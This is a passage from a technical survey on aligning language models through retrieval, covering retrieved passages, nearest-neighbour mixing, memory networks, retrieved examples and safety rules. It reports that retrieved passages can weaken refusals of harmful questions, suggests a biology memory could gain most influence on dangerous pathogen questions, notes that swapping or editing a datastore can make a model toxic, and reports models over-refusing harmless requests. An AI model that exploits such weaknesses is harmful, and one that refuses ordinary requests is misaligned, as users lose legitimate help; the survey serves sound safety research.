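A later study only partly supports the finding about safe passages. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the passages themselves, so they knew whether they contained the answer. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. All five gave the most harmful responses when a passage contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 6.4% of the questions correctly without passages and 41.3% when a passage contained the answer.

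Three of the models were about as safe as they had been without passages, or safer, when given passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly less safe. The two studies may disagree partly because An and colleagues counted a passage as unsafe only if two classifiers agreed, so some of their "safe" passages may have contained harmful answers. The studies also used different models and questions.

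All five models were safer with unrelated passages than with none, which suggests that a longer prompt alone does not weaken refusals. But many of the refusals with unrelated passages only stated that the documents lacked the information, which gives no protection once the search finds a passage that contains it.

These results concern models on their own, and an operator can add filters for requests, passages and responses. An and colleagues recommend including retrieval tasks in safety training. They concluded that the safest model without passages would probably be the safest with them. In the later study, Phi-4 was the safest in both cases, but Qwen went from third safest of the five models without passages to least safe when a passage contained the answer.

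## Does alignment survive when retrieved predictions are mixed into the output?

A developer can attach a datastore to an aligned model and mix the model's next-token probabilities with those from the datastore, as a nearest-neighbour language model does. This doesn't change the model's weights, but part of each prediction now comes from documents that weren't written as replies to requests.

An invented example illustrates the risk. Suppose a user asks for a numbered list, and the aligned model gives the right formatting token a probability of 0.90. The datastore holds encyclopedia prose with few numbered lists, so the retrieved distribution gives that token only 0.05. With λ = 0.3, the mixture gives it

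$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.645$$

If the response needs ten such tokens and the software samples each one at random from the probabilities, the chance of getting all ten right falls from about 35% to about 1%.

The damage depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, it still picks the right token, which has a probability of 0.645, and the list is unchanged. The example also counts one wrong token as a failure, which is strict because a model can often recover from one.

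The figure of 0.05 is realistic for some ordinary words. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities that a base model and a retriever gave to particular words in Wikipedia text. For "on" in "a guest-starring role on the television series", the model gave 45.5% and the retriever 8.1%. For "1906" in a sentence about the launch of HMS Dreadnought, the model gave 1.6% and the retriever 40.6%. These cases are hand-picked, but they fit the earlier finding that retrieval helps with rare facts and makes many other tokens less likely. Formatting is probably more like "on" than "1906", so retrieval would tend to make it less likely too.

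### Copying text into a chat model's answers

*Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mixes retrieved text into the output of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's aligned model, without further training. Its system, NEST, first uses the request to find 40 passages among about 33 million from Wikipedia. It then runs the model over these passages to get a vector for every position, so it needs no permanent index of single tokens. At each step of the answer, it looks up the 1,024 nearest positions and the tokens that followed them.

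NEST doesn't use a constant mixing weight. It gives the retrieved distribution more influence when the best match is much closer than the worst:

$$\lambda_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha - d_{\min}/d_{\max}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the squared distances to the nearest and farthest of the 1,024 neighbours. Li and colleagues use λ for the language model's share, which is one minus the λ used here. For Wikipedia they set α to 0.3 and τ to 0.1. If $d_{\min}$ is a tenth of $d_{\max}$, λ is 0.88. If it is six tenths, λ is 0.05 and the output comes almost entirely from the chat model.

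When λ is at least 0.5, NEST copies more than one token. It takes the most probable token in the mixture, finds the best-matching place where that token occurs in the passages, and proposes the 64-token span that starts there. It then checks the span token by token, using

$$P(\text{accept } w) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\text{mix}}(w)}{\gamma\, \max_{w'} P_{\text{mix}}(w')}\right)$$

The software cuts the span at the first token for which this value is 0.5 or less, and picks the most probable token there instead. If the whole span passes, the software keeps copying from the same document.

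This test is lenient. For the 70-billion-weight model, γ is 0.05, so a copied token passes if it has more than 2.5% of the top candidate's probability. The aligned model is also less able to reject a span than the formula may suggest, because the mixture includes the retrieved distribution. Suppose a user wants an answer in French and NEST proposes an English span. If λ is 0.5 and the retrieved distribution gives the next English word a probability of 0.1, the mixture gives it at least 0.05, so the word passes even if the chat model gives it zero probability.

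NEST improved the answers to factual requests. The table gives scores on FActScore, which splits a generated biography into individual claims, checks how many are supported, and penalizes short answers.

| Llama 2 Chat | Alone | Fixed λ of 0.3 | NEST | Passages in the prompt | NEST and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 27.2 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| 13B | 28.8 | 31.1 | 35.7 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
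| 70B | 34.2 | 36.1 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 59.2 |

NEST beat both the chat model alone and a fixed λ at every model size. In a separate ablation on the smallest model, the variable weight accounted for 6.8 of the 12 points that NEST gained over a fixed λ, and the acceptance test accounted for the rest. But putting passages in the prompt did much better than NEST alone, and with that method the aligned model still generates every token.

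NEST's clearer advantages are speed and attribution. With NEST, the 70B model wrote biographies 1.8 times as fast because it could check many copied tokens at once. However, the chat model in this comparison ran on software that Li and colleagues had not optimised for speed. On biographies and Natural Questions, 33% to 96% of the output tokens came directly from a document that a reader could look up. The lowest figure is for a version that also had passages in its prompt, and the share for NEST alone was at least 52%.

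The highest figure is for the 7B model's biographies, where 95.5% of the tokens came from retrieval and the aligned model wrote only the rest. This works for a biography because Wikipedia articles already have roughly the right form. A biography written for a six-year-old, or in the form of a job application, would be a much harder test.

Li and colleagues did not test whether a model still follows detailed instructions or refuses harmful requests when retrieved predictions are mixed into its output. Their benchmarks cover continuing Wikipedia and legal text, four sets of factual questions, common misconceptions, biographies and multiple-choice exams. On alignment, the results show only that a chat model can still answer simple questions when it copies much of its text.

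### Replacing the search with a trained network

Searching a datastore at every token is slow, and the raw results are often erratic. A memory model avoids the search by learning to predict what the retriever would have returned. To train one, the developer builds a datastore and records the retrieved distribution for each position in the corpus, leaving out the position itself so that it can't find its own answer. The network then learns from the loss

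$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, \text{KL}\big(P_{k\text{NN}} \,\|\, P_{\text{mem}}\big) + (1-\beta)\,\big(-\log P_{\text{mem}}(y)\big)$$

The first part of the loss, a KL divergence, pulls the memory's predictions towards the retriever's, and the second part is the ordinary loss for the token *y* that actually came next. After training, the developer can discard the datastore. The memory and the language model receive the same text, and the software mixes their probabilities using a weight λ.

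Memory Decoder, by Cao and colleagues, uses a small language model as the memory and sets β to 0.5. With 124 million weights, it lowered GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.89 to 13.36, compared with 15.62 for live retrieval. It also avoided some of the retriever's weaknesses, giving "on" a probability of 40.1%, close to the language model's 45.5%, while raising "1906" to 98.7%. The ordinary loss probably helps because it penalises the memory for giving common words too little probability.

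*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory network that receives only the language model's hidden vector, instead of the text, and turns it into a distribution over the next token. A memory with a billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes, while the datastore for the same 5 billion tokens would need 40 terabytes. The system produces its first token 2.5 times as fast as one that puts five passages in the prompt.

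In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a datastore of 207 billion tokens and trained much larger memories, with up to 6.9 billion weights. Adding the largest one to Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million weights, raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34. That is slightly above the score of Pythia-12B, which has more weights than the small model and its memory combined.

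One of the main attractions of retrieval is that an operator can remove a document by deleting it. A memory model doesn't allow this, and it may even make its training text easier to extract. In the scaling study, a biology memory reproduced the next 16 tokens word for word for 49.7% of its training examples, compared with 42.4% for a model trained in the ordinary way on the same data.

All these experiments used base models and one fixed λ for each task or domain. They are evidence that memories add knowledge, but they did not test whether alignment survives, because the models had not been aligned.

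Keeping a model's original weights unchanged does not guarantee that it keeps its original abilities. *Deep Fusion Memory* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) feeds a memory into a model's hidden layers instead of mixing the outputs. This raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on six question sets from 22.71 to 26.46, but lowered its score on one of them, WebQuestions, from 41.78 to 39.47.

### Breaking answers that were already right

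An average score can hide this kind of damage, because newly corrected answers offset newly broken ones. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) counted the two separately on 38,627 factual questions, with the base model Mistral 7B. With λ at 0.3, MLP Memory corrected 633 wrong answers and broke 482 right ones, a net gain of less than half a percentage point. Broken answers matter more for an aligned model, because it already gets right most of the behaviour that alignment teaches.

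Han and colleagues trace much of the problem to overconfidence. In the retrieved distributions that the memory learned to imitate, a single token had at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions, compared with only 22% of positions for the base model.

The effect of such certainty follows from the mixing formula. Let *y* be the token that the language model prefers and *v* another token, and write *p* for the model's probabilities and *q* for the memory's. The mixture ranks *v* above *y* when

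$$\lambda\,\big[q(v) - q(y)\big] > (1-\lambda)\,\big[p(y) - p(v)\big]$$

If the memory puts all its probability on *v*, the left side equals λ, and the right side can't exceed 1 − λ. So when λ is above one half, the memory overrides the language model at every such token, whatever probabilities the model assigns. With a smaller λ, the model's choice survives only if the model prefers it by a large enough margin. For example, with λ = 0.3, *y* remains the most likely token if the model gives *y* 0.9 and *v* 0.1, but *v* overtakes it if the model gives them 0.6 and 0.3.

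Han and colleagues' own system, ResMem, combines the two networks differently. The memory adds a correction to the language model's scores before the software turns these into probabilities, and it learns the correction from the same model reading retrieved passages. In the ideal case where the memory matches its training target exactly, it overrides the language model only if

$$\gamma\, m_{\text{target}} > (1-\gamma)\, m_{\text{model}}$$

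Here γ is the strength of the correction, and each *m* is the log of the ratio of the two competing tokens' probabilities. This log ratio has no upper limit, so a very confident model is hard to override even when γ is large.

ResMem did better on both counts, correcting 704 answers and breaking 381. When the researchers trained both kinds of memory on the same targets, however, the correction method was more cautious: it preserved more right answers (96.1% against 94.1%) but repaired fewer wrong ones (1.5% against 2.3%). It is unknown whether this caution would protect instruction following, because the experiments used a base model and mostly factual questions.

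### A separate weight for each token

In *MemSFT* (July 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues attached memories to aligned models to teach them a specialised subject without the loss of general ability that fine-tuning often causes. They then measured how well the models still followed instructions. Their main experiments use the aligned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 to 235 billion weights.

The biology experiment used 500,000 instruction examples covering 21 tasks, such as classifying a stretch of DNA or predicting a protein's stability. The nearest-neighbour datastore was built from the answers only, with the questions serving as context. An 8-billion-parameter memory was then trained to imitate this retriever, with β set to 0.3, so no search is needed at run time. The same memory was used with every Qwen3 model.

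A small network called the router sets λ for each token. Its inputs are the hidden vectors of the language model and the memory, along with measures of how certain each one is about the next token. Training leaves both large models unchanged and adjusts only the router, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = -\log P_{\text{mix}}(y_t) + c\,\lambda_t$$

The first part is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, applied to the mixture. The second discourages use of the memory on general examples, where *c* is 6.4, and encourages it on examples from the special subject, where *c* is −6.4. Raising λ from 0 to 1 on a general token adds as much to the loss as making the correct token 600 times less probable. Wang and colleagues used 2,250 biology examples and 15,336 general ones for the biology router.

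The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights. The general average covers IFEval, MATH-500 and three tests of academic and regional knowledge.

| Method | Biology | IFEval (exact constraints) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 6.64 | 85.7 | 96.4 | 83.22 |
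| Full fine-tuning | 41.16 | 18.9 | 31.2 | 51.83 |
| LoRA | 32.07 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 73.61 |
| Memory, λ fixed at 0.1 | 6.28 | – | – | 83.21 |
| Memory, λ fixed at 0.7 | 29.65 | – | – | 44.34 |
| Memory, learned λ | 42.92 | 85.4 | 96.5 | 83.62 |

With a learned λ, the model improved as much on biology as it did with full fine-tuning and lost almost none of its instruction following. No fixed value came close. At 0.1 the memory didn't help, and at 0.7 it severely damaged the model's general abilities, as the inequality above would suggest. Most of the general tests also let the model reason at length before answering, so the memory could disrupt its reasoning at many points.

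The pattern held for other models and in another domain. The same biology memory raised the score of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 1.14 to 42.05 and left its IFEval score at 84.8. A legal memory raised Qwen3-14B's score on Chinese legal tasks from 49.83 to 56.47. LoRA did equally well on those tasks but lowered the model's IFEval score by 15 points, while the memory raised it by one. An experiment with Llama 2 13B and a separately trained memory gave similar results, so the method isn't specific to Qwen3.

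The comparison with fine-tuning somewhat favors the memory, because full fine-tuning used only examples from the special subject, while the router was also trained on general ones. The biology data is also unusually destructive because long strings of DNA and protein letters look nothing like normal conversation. When Wang and colleagues added 500,000 general examples to the LoRA training, the LoRA model forgot less but still did worse than the memory on both biology and general ability. The memory requires extra computation that fine-tuning avoids, since an additional 8-billion-weight model must process every response.

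### Why the learned weight works

The router's weights in individual responses suggest how it preserves alignment. In an answer about the speed of seismic waves underground, λ averaged 0.20 on function words such as "at" and "with", 0.43 on technical terms and 0.99 on the numbers of the predicted profile. In a biology answer, it averaged 0.18 during the explanation and reached 0.93 on the classification, "positive". In two mathematics problems, λ averaged below 0.04 even on the numbers, so the router did not rely on the memory for every number.

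A weight near zero removes the problem in the invented example: with λ at 0.001 for each formatting token, the chance of getting all ten right stays at about 35%. But if λ were 0.20, the average for function words in the seismic answer, that chance would still fall to about 4%.

That second figure is probably too pessimistic for MemSFT, because its memory was trained on answers. With β at 0.3, ordinary instruction tuning gets 70% of the weight in the memory's training loss. The memory is therefore closer to a second instruction-tuned model than to a collection of encyclopedia articles, and is unlikely to assign a needed formatting token a probability of only 0.05. The experiment shows that a model can stay aligned when its predictions are mixed with those of a specialist trained on answers, but it is weaker evidence about mixing in raw documents.

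It is weaker still for a live datastore. The router takes the memory's hidden vector as input, and a plain search doesn't produce one, although the distances that NEST uses might work instead. An operator can also add documents long after the router is trained, and the router may then give them too much or too little weight.

A learned weight doesn't always help much. When Han and colleagues trained one with ResMem on factual questions, exact-match accuracy rose by only 0.07 points, probably because their correction was already useful on most of the test questions and did limited harm on the rest. In MemSFT, the memory is essential for one kind of request and harmful for others, so there is much more to gain from distinguishing the two.

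This also limits what the IFEval result can show. IFEval's requests are general, and the router is supposed to leave the memory almost unused on such requests. The system still followed instructions largely because the aligned model generated the text with almost no input from the memory. It is harder to follow instructions when a request needs the memory and also sets conditions, such as a question about a protein that must be answered in French in under 50 words. Wang and colleagues tested biology and instruction following separately, so their scores don't cover requests that combine the two.

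### Requests that the model should refuse

None of the five general tests for MemSFT measures refusals. Good scores on mathematics and exact constraints don't show that a model will refuse harmful requests, because a model can follow instructions perfectly and comply with harmful ones too. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt had also made refusals less reliable.

Alignment may survive better on general requests than on specialised ones. If someone asks how to pick a lock, a biology router would probably give the memory almost no weight, and the aligned model would refuse as before. But a dangerous question about a pathogen resembles the examples on which training pushed λ up, and the memory learned from biology data in which questions are normally answered. The router could therefore give the memory the most influence on the requests that a biology model most needs to refuse.

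The start of the response would matter most. Suppose, in another invented example, that the aligned model begins a refusal with probability 0.98 and the memory with probability 0.02. The mixture would begin a refusal with probability 0.79 at λ = 0.2 and 0.12 at λ = 0.9. Including refusals in the memory's training data, or dangerous biology questions among the router's general examples, might prevent this drop. Both would be easy to try, since neither requires changing the aligned model.

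## Can retrieved examples replace fine-tuning?

MemSFT paired an already aligned model with a datastore of specialised answers. The reverse arrangement pairs a base model with a datastore of examples of good behaviour. The system retrieves examples that suit each request and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Retrieving similar requests

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tries this with the base version of Llama 2 13B. The datastore holds 9,716 requests from Open Assistant, a public chat dataset, each with a response from ChatGPT. For every new request, an encoder finds the most similar stored requests. These requests and their responses go before the new request, with the closest match last. "Question:" comes before each request and "Here's an example answer:" before each response, so the base model only has to continue the pattern. The examples can take up 3,000 of the 4,096 tokens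 that Llama 2 can process at once, and an average of 9.4 examples fit.

GPT-4 then compared the responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts with DaVinci003's, one of the OpenAI models from the LIMA study. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Model | Source of alignment | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | none | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 random examples in the prompt | 62.9 |
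| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 retrieved examples in the prompt | 78.4 |
| Guanaco 13B | fine-tuning on about 9,000 examples | 76.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Meta's instruction and preference training | 84.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.4 retrieved examples in the prompt | 88.5 |

Random examples produced about three quarters of the 13B model's improvement, so the base model mostly needed a few examples of any kind, as with URIAL's fixed prompt. Closely matching the examples to the query added another 15.5 points.

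Retrieval appears to do slightly better than fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model, Guanaco, is built on the older Llama 1. When Han used retrieval with Llama 1 13B, it won only 36.7% of comparisons, less than half of Guanaco's share. Llama 1 can process only half as many tokens as Llama 2, so the prompt had room for an average of 3.2 examples. Llama 2 13B Chat is a fairer comparison because it has the same base model as the Llama 2 retrieval setup, and it did better than retrieval. The gap was wider when both were compared with ChatGPT, a stronger opponent. Llama 2 13B Chat won or drew 58.0% of those comparisons, while the base model with retrieved examples won or drew 38.0%.

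Lin and colleagues got a weaker result for Han's method when they compared it with URIAL. With examples retrieved from a store of 800,000, Llama 2 7B averaged 3.72 out of 5, against 4.33 with URIAL. On helpfulness, retrieval scored 3.98, close to the chat version's 4.10. The biggest difference was in safety, where retrieval scored 2.17, URIAL 4.29 and the chat version 5.00. One of URIAL's fixed examples is a careful answer to a question about torturing a friend, while a prompt built by retrieval includes such an answer only if the search finds one.

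Han's own examples include a similar failure. A user asked the model for a brutal insult with swearing. ChatGPT had refused the two closest stored requests, for a dirty joke and for help with cursing someone, but answered the next three normally. The model sometimes refused and sometimes insulted the user. Han suspects that the mixed examples caused this.

### Newer base models

Later tests on newer base models have mostly used the same examples for every request. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for each turn.

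| Model | Base model with URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 5.31 | 8.27 / 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

With URIAL, base Llama 2 70B matched its aligned version, but the newer base models scored well below theirs, especially in the second turn. URIAL's examples contain only one turn each. Extending them to two turns raised base Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score to 6.44, still more than a point below the aligned version's. *RIDE* (2025) reports that base Mistral 7B beat its aligned version on three datasets when the prompt contained restyled examples, but URIAL had already beaten that aligned version.

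Some of URIAL's success also comes from the decoding method. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, a later version of base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 in the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on examples from the same dataset. With up to 50 examples, the two methods gave Mistral almost identical first-turn scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better for 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. But prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving and did much better in the second turn. Prompting may therefore be the better choice for a developer with only a handful of good examples, and fine-tuning for one with thousands.

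Examples can also make models less accurate. In *MedUPS* (2026), a study of uncommon medical cases, five examples that gave only the diagnosis lowered the accuracy of nearly every model, probably because they led the models to reason less. Models given further training outperformed the versions they started from, however many examples the prompt contained.

These results don't rule out retrieval on newer base models, since close matches might add as much as they did for Llama 2. But retrieval would have to make up a large difference.

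### Retrieving good and bad responses

Preference data can also go into a datastore. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) describes RAG-Pref, which keeps preferred and rejected responses in separate stores. For each request, it retrieves the closest responses from both and tells the model to follow the preferred ones and avoid the rejected ones.

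Halloran compared this with preference training on the same data, using versions of Llama 3 8B. All the versions were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests whether retrieval can replace preference training, not all of alignment. The table includes reinforcement learning with PPO and a later method, RTO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2 with RAG-Pref | MT-Bench | MT-Bench with RAG-Pref |
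|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 14.17 | 14.48 | 5.74 | 6.01 |
| Then DPO | 14.46 | 24.82 | 6.00 | 6.19 |
| Then PPO | 18.30 | 28.59 | 6.22 | 6.49 |
| Then RTO | 36.17 | 37.45 | 6.54 | 6.83 |

On AlpacaEval 2, retrieval improved the instruction-tuned model as much as DPO did, but both gains were very small, and RTO's was far larger. Retrieval helped most on models already trained with DPO or PPO, so it seems to work better as an addition to preference training than as a replacement. RAG-Pref also made several aligned models refuse more harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, and combining it with preference training usually helped further.

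Retrieval mainly saves preparation time. For a model with 14 billion weights, DPO took 13.3 hours, while building the two stores took about six seconds. But generating responses to the 115 test requests took 1.8 hours with retrieval and 1.4 hours with the DPO model. At that rate, the extra generation time would exceed the training time saved after about 33 such runs, or fewer than 4,000 requests.

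### Steering each token with two datastores

Retrieved behaviour can also enter at the next-token level, as in a nearest-neighbour language model. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, used this to make base models produce less toxic text, such as insults and threats. They built one datastore from online comments that at least half of the human raters had called toxic, and another from comments that no rater had. At each step, the system searches both and combines the results with the language model's own probabilities:

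$$P(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P^{+}_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x)}{P^{-}_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P^{+}_{k\text{NN}}$ comes from the non-toxic store and $P^{-}_{k\text{NN}}$ from the toxic one. The constant α sets their influence, and *From One to Many* (2024), a follow-up study, gives its value as 2. Suppose the language model assigns probability 0.6 to an insult and 0.4 to a neutral word. If the insult is twice as likely in the toxic store as in the non-toxic one, its probability is multiplied by (1/2)² = 0.25, giving 0.15. If the neutral word is equally likely in both stores, it stays at 0.4. After rescaling, the insult's probability is about 0.27.

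This formula has the same form as the solution to the reinforcement learning objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability by exp(*r*/β). The logarithm of the ratio between the two stores' probabilities acts as the reward, and α acts as 1/β. However, Goodtriever applies the formula to each token separately, while a reward model scores a whole response.

Multiplying probabilities avoids two of the problems with mixing them. A common word such as "on" should be about as likely in both stores, so the ratio barely changes its probability. The stores also can't introduce a token that has a very low probability under the language model, because the software removes such tokens before applying the ratio.

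Pozzobon and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, continue 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and the chance that a prompt led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 25% to 4%. The text became slightly less fluent, with its perplexity, measured using a larger version of GPT-2, rising from 24.7 to 27.1.

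Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic text lowered the worst-case score less, to 0.27. DExperts, which uses two fine-tuned models instead of the datastores, reached 0.21, but it took 212% longer than plain GPT-2 to generate text, while Goodtriever took 77% longer. Goodtriever also worked on two other families of base models with up to 6.9 billion weights, although one of them needed different settings and improved less.

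These experiments test only a small part of alignment. The models continued text for 20 tokens and never received requests, so the results don't show whether two datastores could make a base model answer questions. Toxicity also depends largely on wording. Polite instructions for making a poison may contain no words that are more common in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones, so Goodtriever might do nothing to stop them.

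### Retrieving rules

A datastore can also hold rules instead of examples. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 107 safety rules in 21 categories and gave Qwen3 models a tool for looking them up. These models were already aligned, so the rules had to improve on existing safety training. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses on five safety benchmarks, then the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused on five others. STAR-1, a conventional alternative, fine-tunes the model on reasoning about safety rules.

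| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 65.7 / 6.0 | 68.9 / 5.1 | 73.8 / 5.9 |
| Rule lookup without training | 92.8 / 23.4 | 96.6 / 22.7 | 97.7 / 28.4 |
| Fine-tuning with STAR-1 | 90.2 / 22.0 | 91.2 / 18.9 | 92.6 / 18.8 |
| Rule lookup with training | 98.9 / 6.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

Giving the models access to the rules without any training made them safer than fine-tuning on STAR-1 did, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A rule about harassment, for example, may share words with a harmless question, and the model has to recognise that the rule doesn't apply. A model fine-tuned on STAR-1's data, including its harmless examples, refused to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers because it associated the question with harassment.

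Wang and colleagues fixed most of this by training the models to use the rules. The models first learned to imitate about 3,500 examples, some with a lookup and some without, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they began to consult the rules too often. When the researchers added a small penalty for each lookup on sensitive but harmless requests, the 4B model stopped looking up rules for those requests within 50 steps. So the researchers instead gave more weight to whichever choice, looking up or answering directly, was rarer among the attempts at a given request.

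The final results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the same safety classifier supplied the training rewards and graded the tests. One of the five tests of harmless requests, which accounts for most of the improvement, also came from the same source as some of the training data. On the other four, the trained 4B model refused 6.0% of requests on average, compared with 9.5% for retrieval without training and 2.6% for the original model. Because the best version required fine-tuning, the experiment is better evidence for combining fine-tuning with retrieval than for replacing fine-tuning.

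Some researchers would rather retrieve precedents than rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a proposal to guide models with collections of decided cases, much as past rulings guide common-law courts. People may agree on what a model should do in a particular case even when they can't agree on a general principle. At the time of writing, the researchers behind the proposal had not yet used it to align a language model.

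### Editing and controlling the store

The best argument for storing behaviour outside the weights is that the behaviour is then easy to change. Pozzobon and colleagues added toxic comments about five demographic groups to Goodtriever's store, one group at a time. Goodtriever did about as well as a system retrained on all the comments after each addition. Models fine-tuned only on the newest group forgot what they had learned about the earlier ones. Han also points out that one copy of a base model can serve users who want different styles, since only the examples in the prompt have to change.

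Retrieval also makes it easier to find the cause of a bad response. Han could list the stored requests retrieved when the model produced insults and see that only some were paired with refusals, which suggests adding more refusals. After fine-tuning, it is much harder to connect a response to particular training examples. But a list of retrieved entries shows only what was in the prompt, not which entry caused the response.

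Retrieving examples for every request takes more computation than using a fixed prompt. The software can process a fixed prompt such as URIAL's once and reuse the result, but as Lin and colleagues note, it has to process retrieved examples afresh each time. In Han's setup, the examples could fill nearly three quarters of the context, leaving little room for a long document or conversation. Newer models have much longer contexts, so the extra computation is now a bigger concern than the lack of space.

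Mistakes in the store can also have large effects. Zhao and colleagues shifted the answers in a six-example prompt by one place, so each answer followed the wrong question. Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score dropped from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples.

Someone could also do this kind of damage on purpose. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that swapping Goodtriever's two datastores would make a model more toxic, because it inverts the ratio in the formula. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's alignment, but it requires access to the weights and some training. When a model's behaviour depends on retrieval, anyone who can edit the datastore can change that behaviour from the next request on.

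## What would it take to align a model that writes by retrieving phrases?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a phrase-retrieval generator with instruction tuning or preference training, although one may exist among the many papers that cite Cao and colleagues. The nearest successor found is *DVAGen* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a software framework. Its developers added phrases to much newer models than GPT-2, but they used base models and tested them only on continuing Wikipedia articles.

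Any account of how to align such a model is therefore an inference from published designs, not a report of results. The probabilities in the worked examples below are invented.

### Cutting responses into phrases

Instruction tuning needs a correct target at every step. If a training response reads "Toronto, the largest city in Canada", the developer has to decide whether to treat the last five words as one phrase or as several tokens and, if they are one phrase, which copy the model should retrieve. The procedure that Cao and colleagues used to choose targets in ordinary text could also run on instruction data, with single tokens wherever the index has no match.

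Instruction tuning would be cheaper if, like Cao and colleagues' original training, it changed only the prefix encoder and left the phrase index alone. The drawback is that the model could learn which phrases to choose, but not change how the index represents them. If the prefix vector is *q*, the gap between the scores of two phrases with vectors *a* and *b* is

$$q \cdot a - q \cdot b = q \cdot (a - b) \le \lVert q \rVert\, \lVert a - b \rVert$$

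Suppose "safe during pregnancy" and "unsafe during pregnancy" have nearly the same vector because they occur in similar sentences. Then the right-hand side is small, and training *q* cannot reliably separate them. The model would have to learn to generate those words as tokens instead.

A Wikipedia index also has few phrases for refusing a request, asking what the user meant or giving advice. The filter that Cao and colleagues used worsens this shortage by removing interjections, modal verbs and whole clauses, so "I can't help with that" would be missing even if an article contained it. The filter also removes phrases that are too common or too rare. If its frequency scores use natural logarithms and count the 29 million blocks of text in the collection, a five-word phrase must occur in roughly 18 to 164 blocks to stay in the index. Most stock phrases in helpful answers are probably far more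 common than that.

A developer could add good responses to the index. But the index would then contain each training response, and the model could learn simply to look it up. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide each response's phrases while the model trains on it, much as developers of memory models leave out the position being predicted. Size is another concern. Asai and colleagues point out that an index of phrases is often much larger than an index of passages from the same text.

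The shortage needn't prevent alignment, because the model can always generate single tokens instead. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, text quality improved as the share of single tokens rose to about 89%, since a badly chosen phrase does more damage than a badly chosen token. An aligned version might write its refusals and questions in tokens and use phrases for names and facts. But if hardly any training response contains a phrase from the index, the model may learn never to retrieve, and it would then work like a small ordinary chatbot and leave its index unused.

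Liu and colleagues ran into a related problem with their dynamic vocabulary, which adds phrases to a model's list of tokens. They found it crucial to mix phrases and tokens properly in the training text, and kept at least five tokens between phrases. They also had to train the model with wrong candidates that were slightly too short or too long. This gave a perplexity of 8.0, compared with 17.0 when the wrong candidates were other phrases from the same batch. Choosing where to end a phrase matters even more for an aligned model, because it also has to stop when the answer is complete.

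### The probability of a whole response

Preference training with DPO compares how probable the chosen and rejected responses are under the current model and the starting one. A phrase-retrieval generator can write the same response in several ways, so its probability is a sum. Cao and colleagues illustrate the different ways with the sentence "The moon rises". With invented probabilities, they might look like this:

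| Way of writing the sentence | Calculation | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The", "moon", "rises" | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.006 | 24% |
| "The moon", "rises" | 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.015 | 60% |
| "The moon rises" | 0.004 | 0.004 | 16% |

The total probability of the sentence is 0.025, of which writing it token by token contributes 0.006, or 24%. Existing DPO software would calculate only that 0.006.

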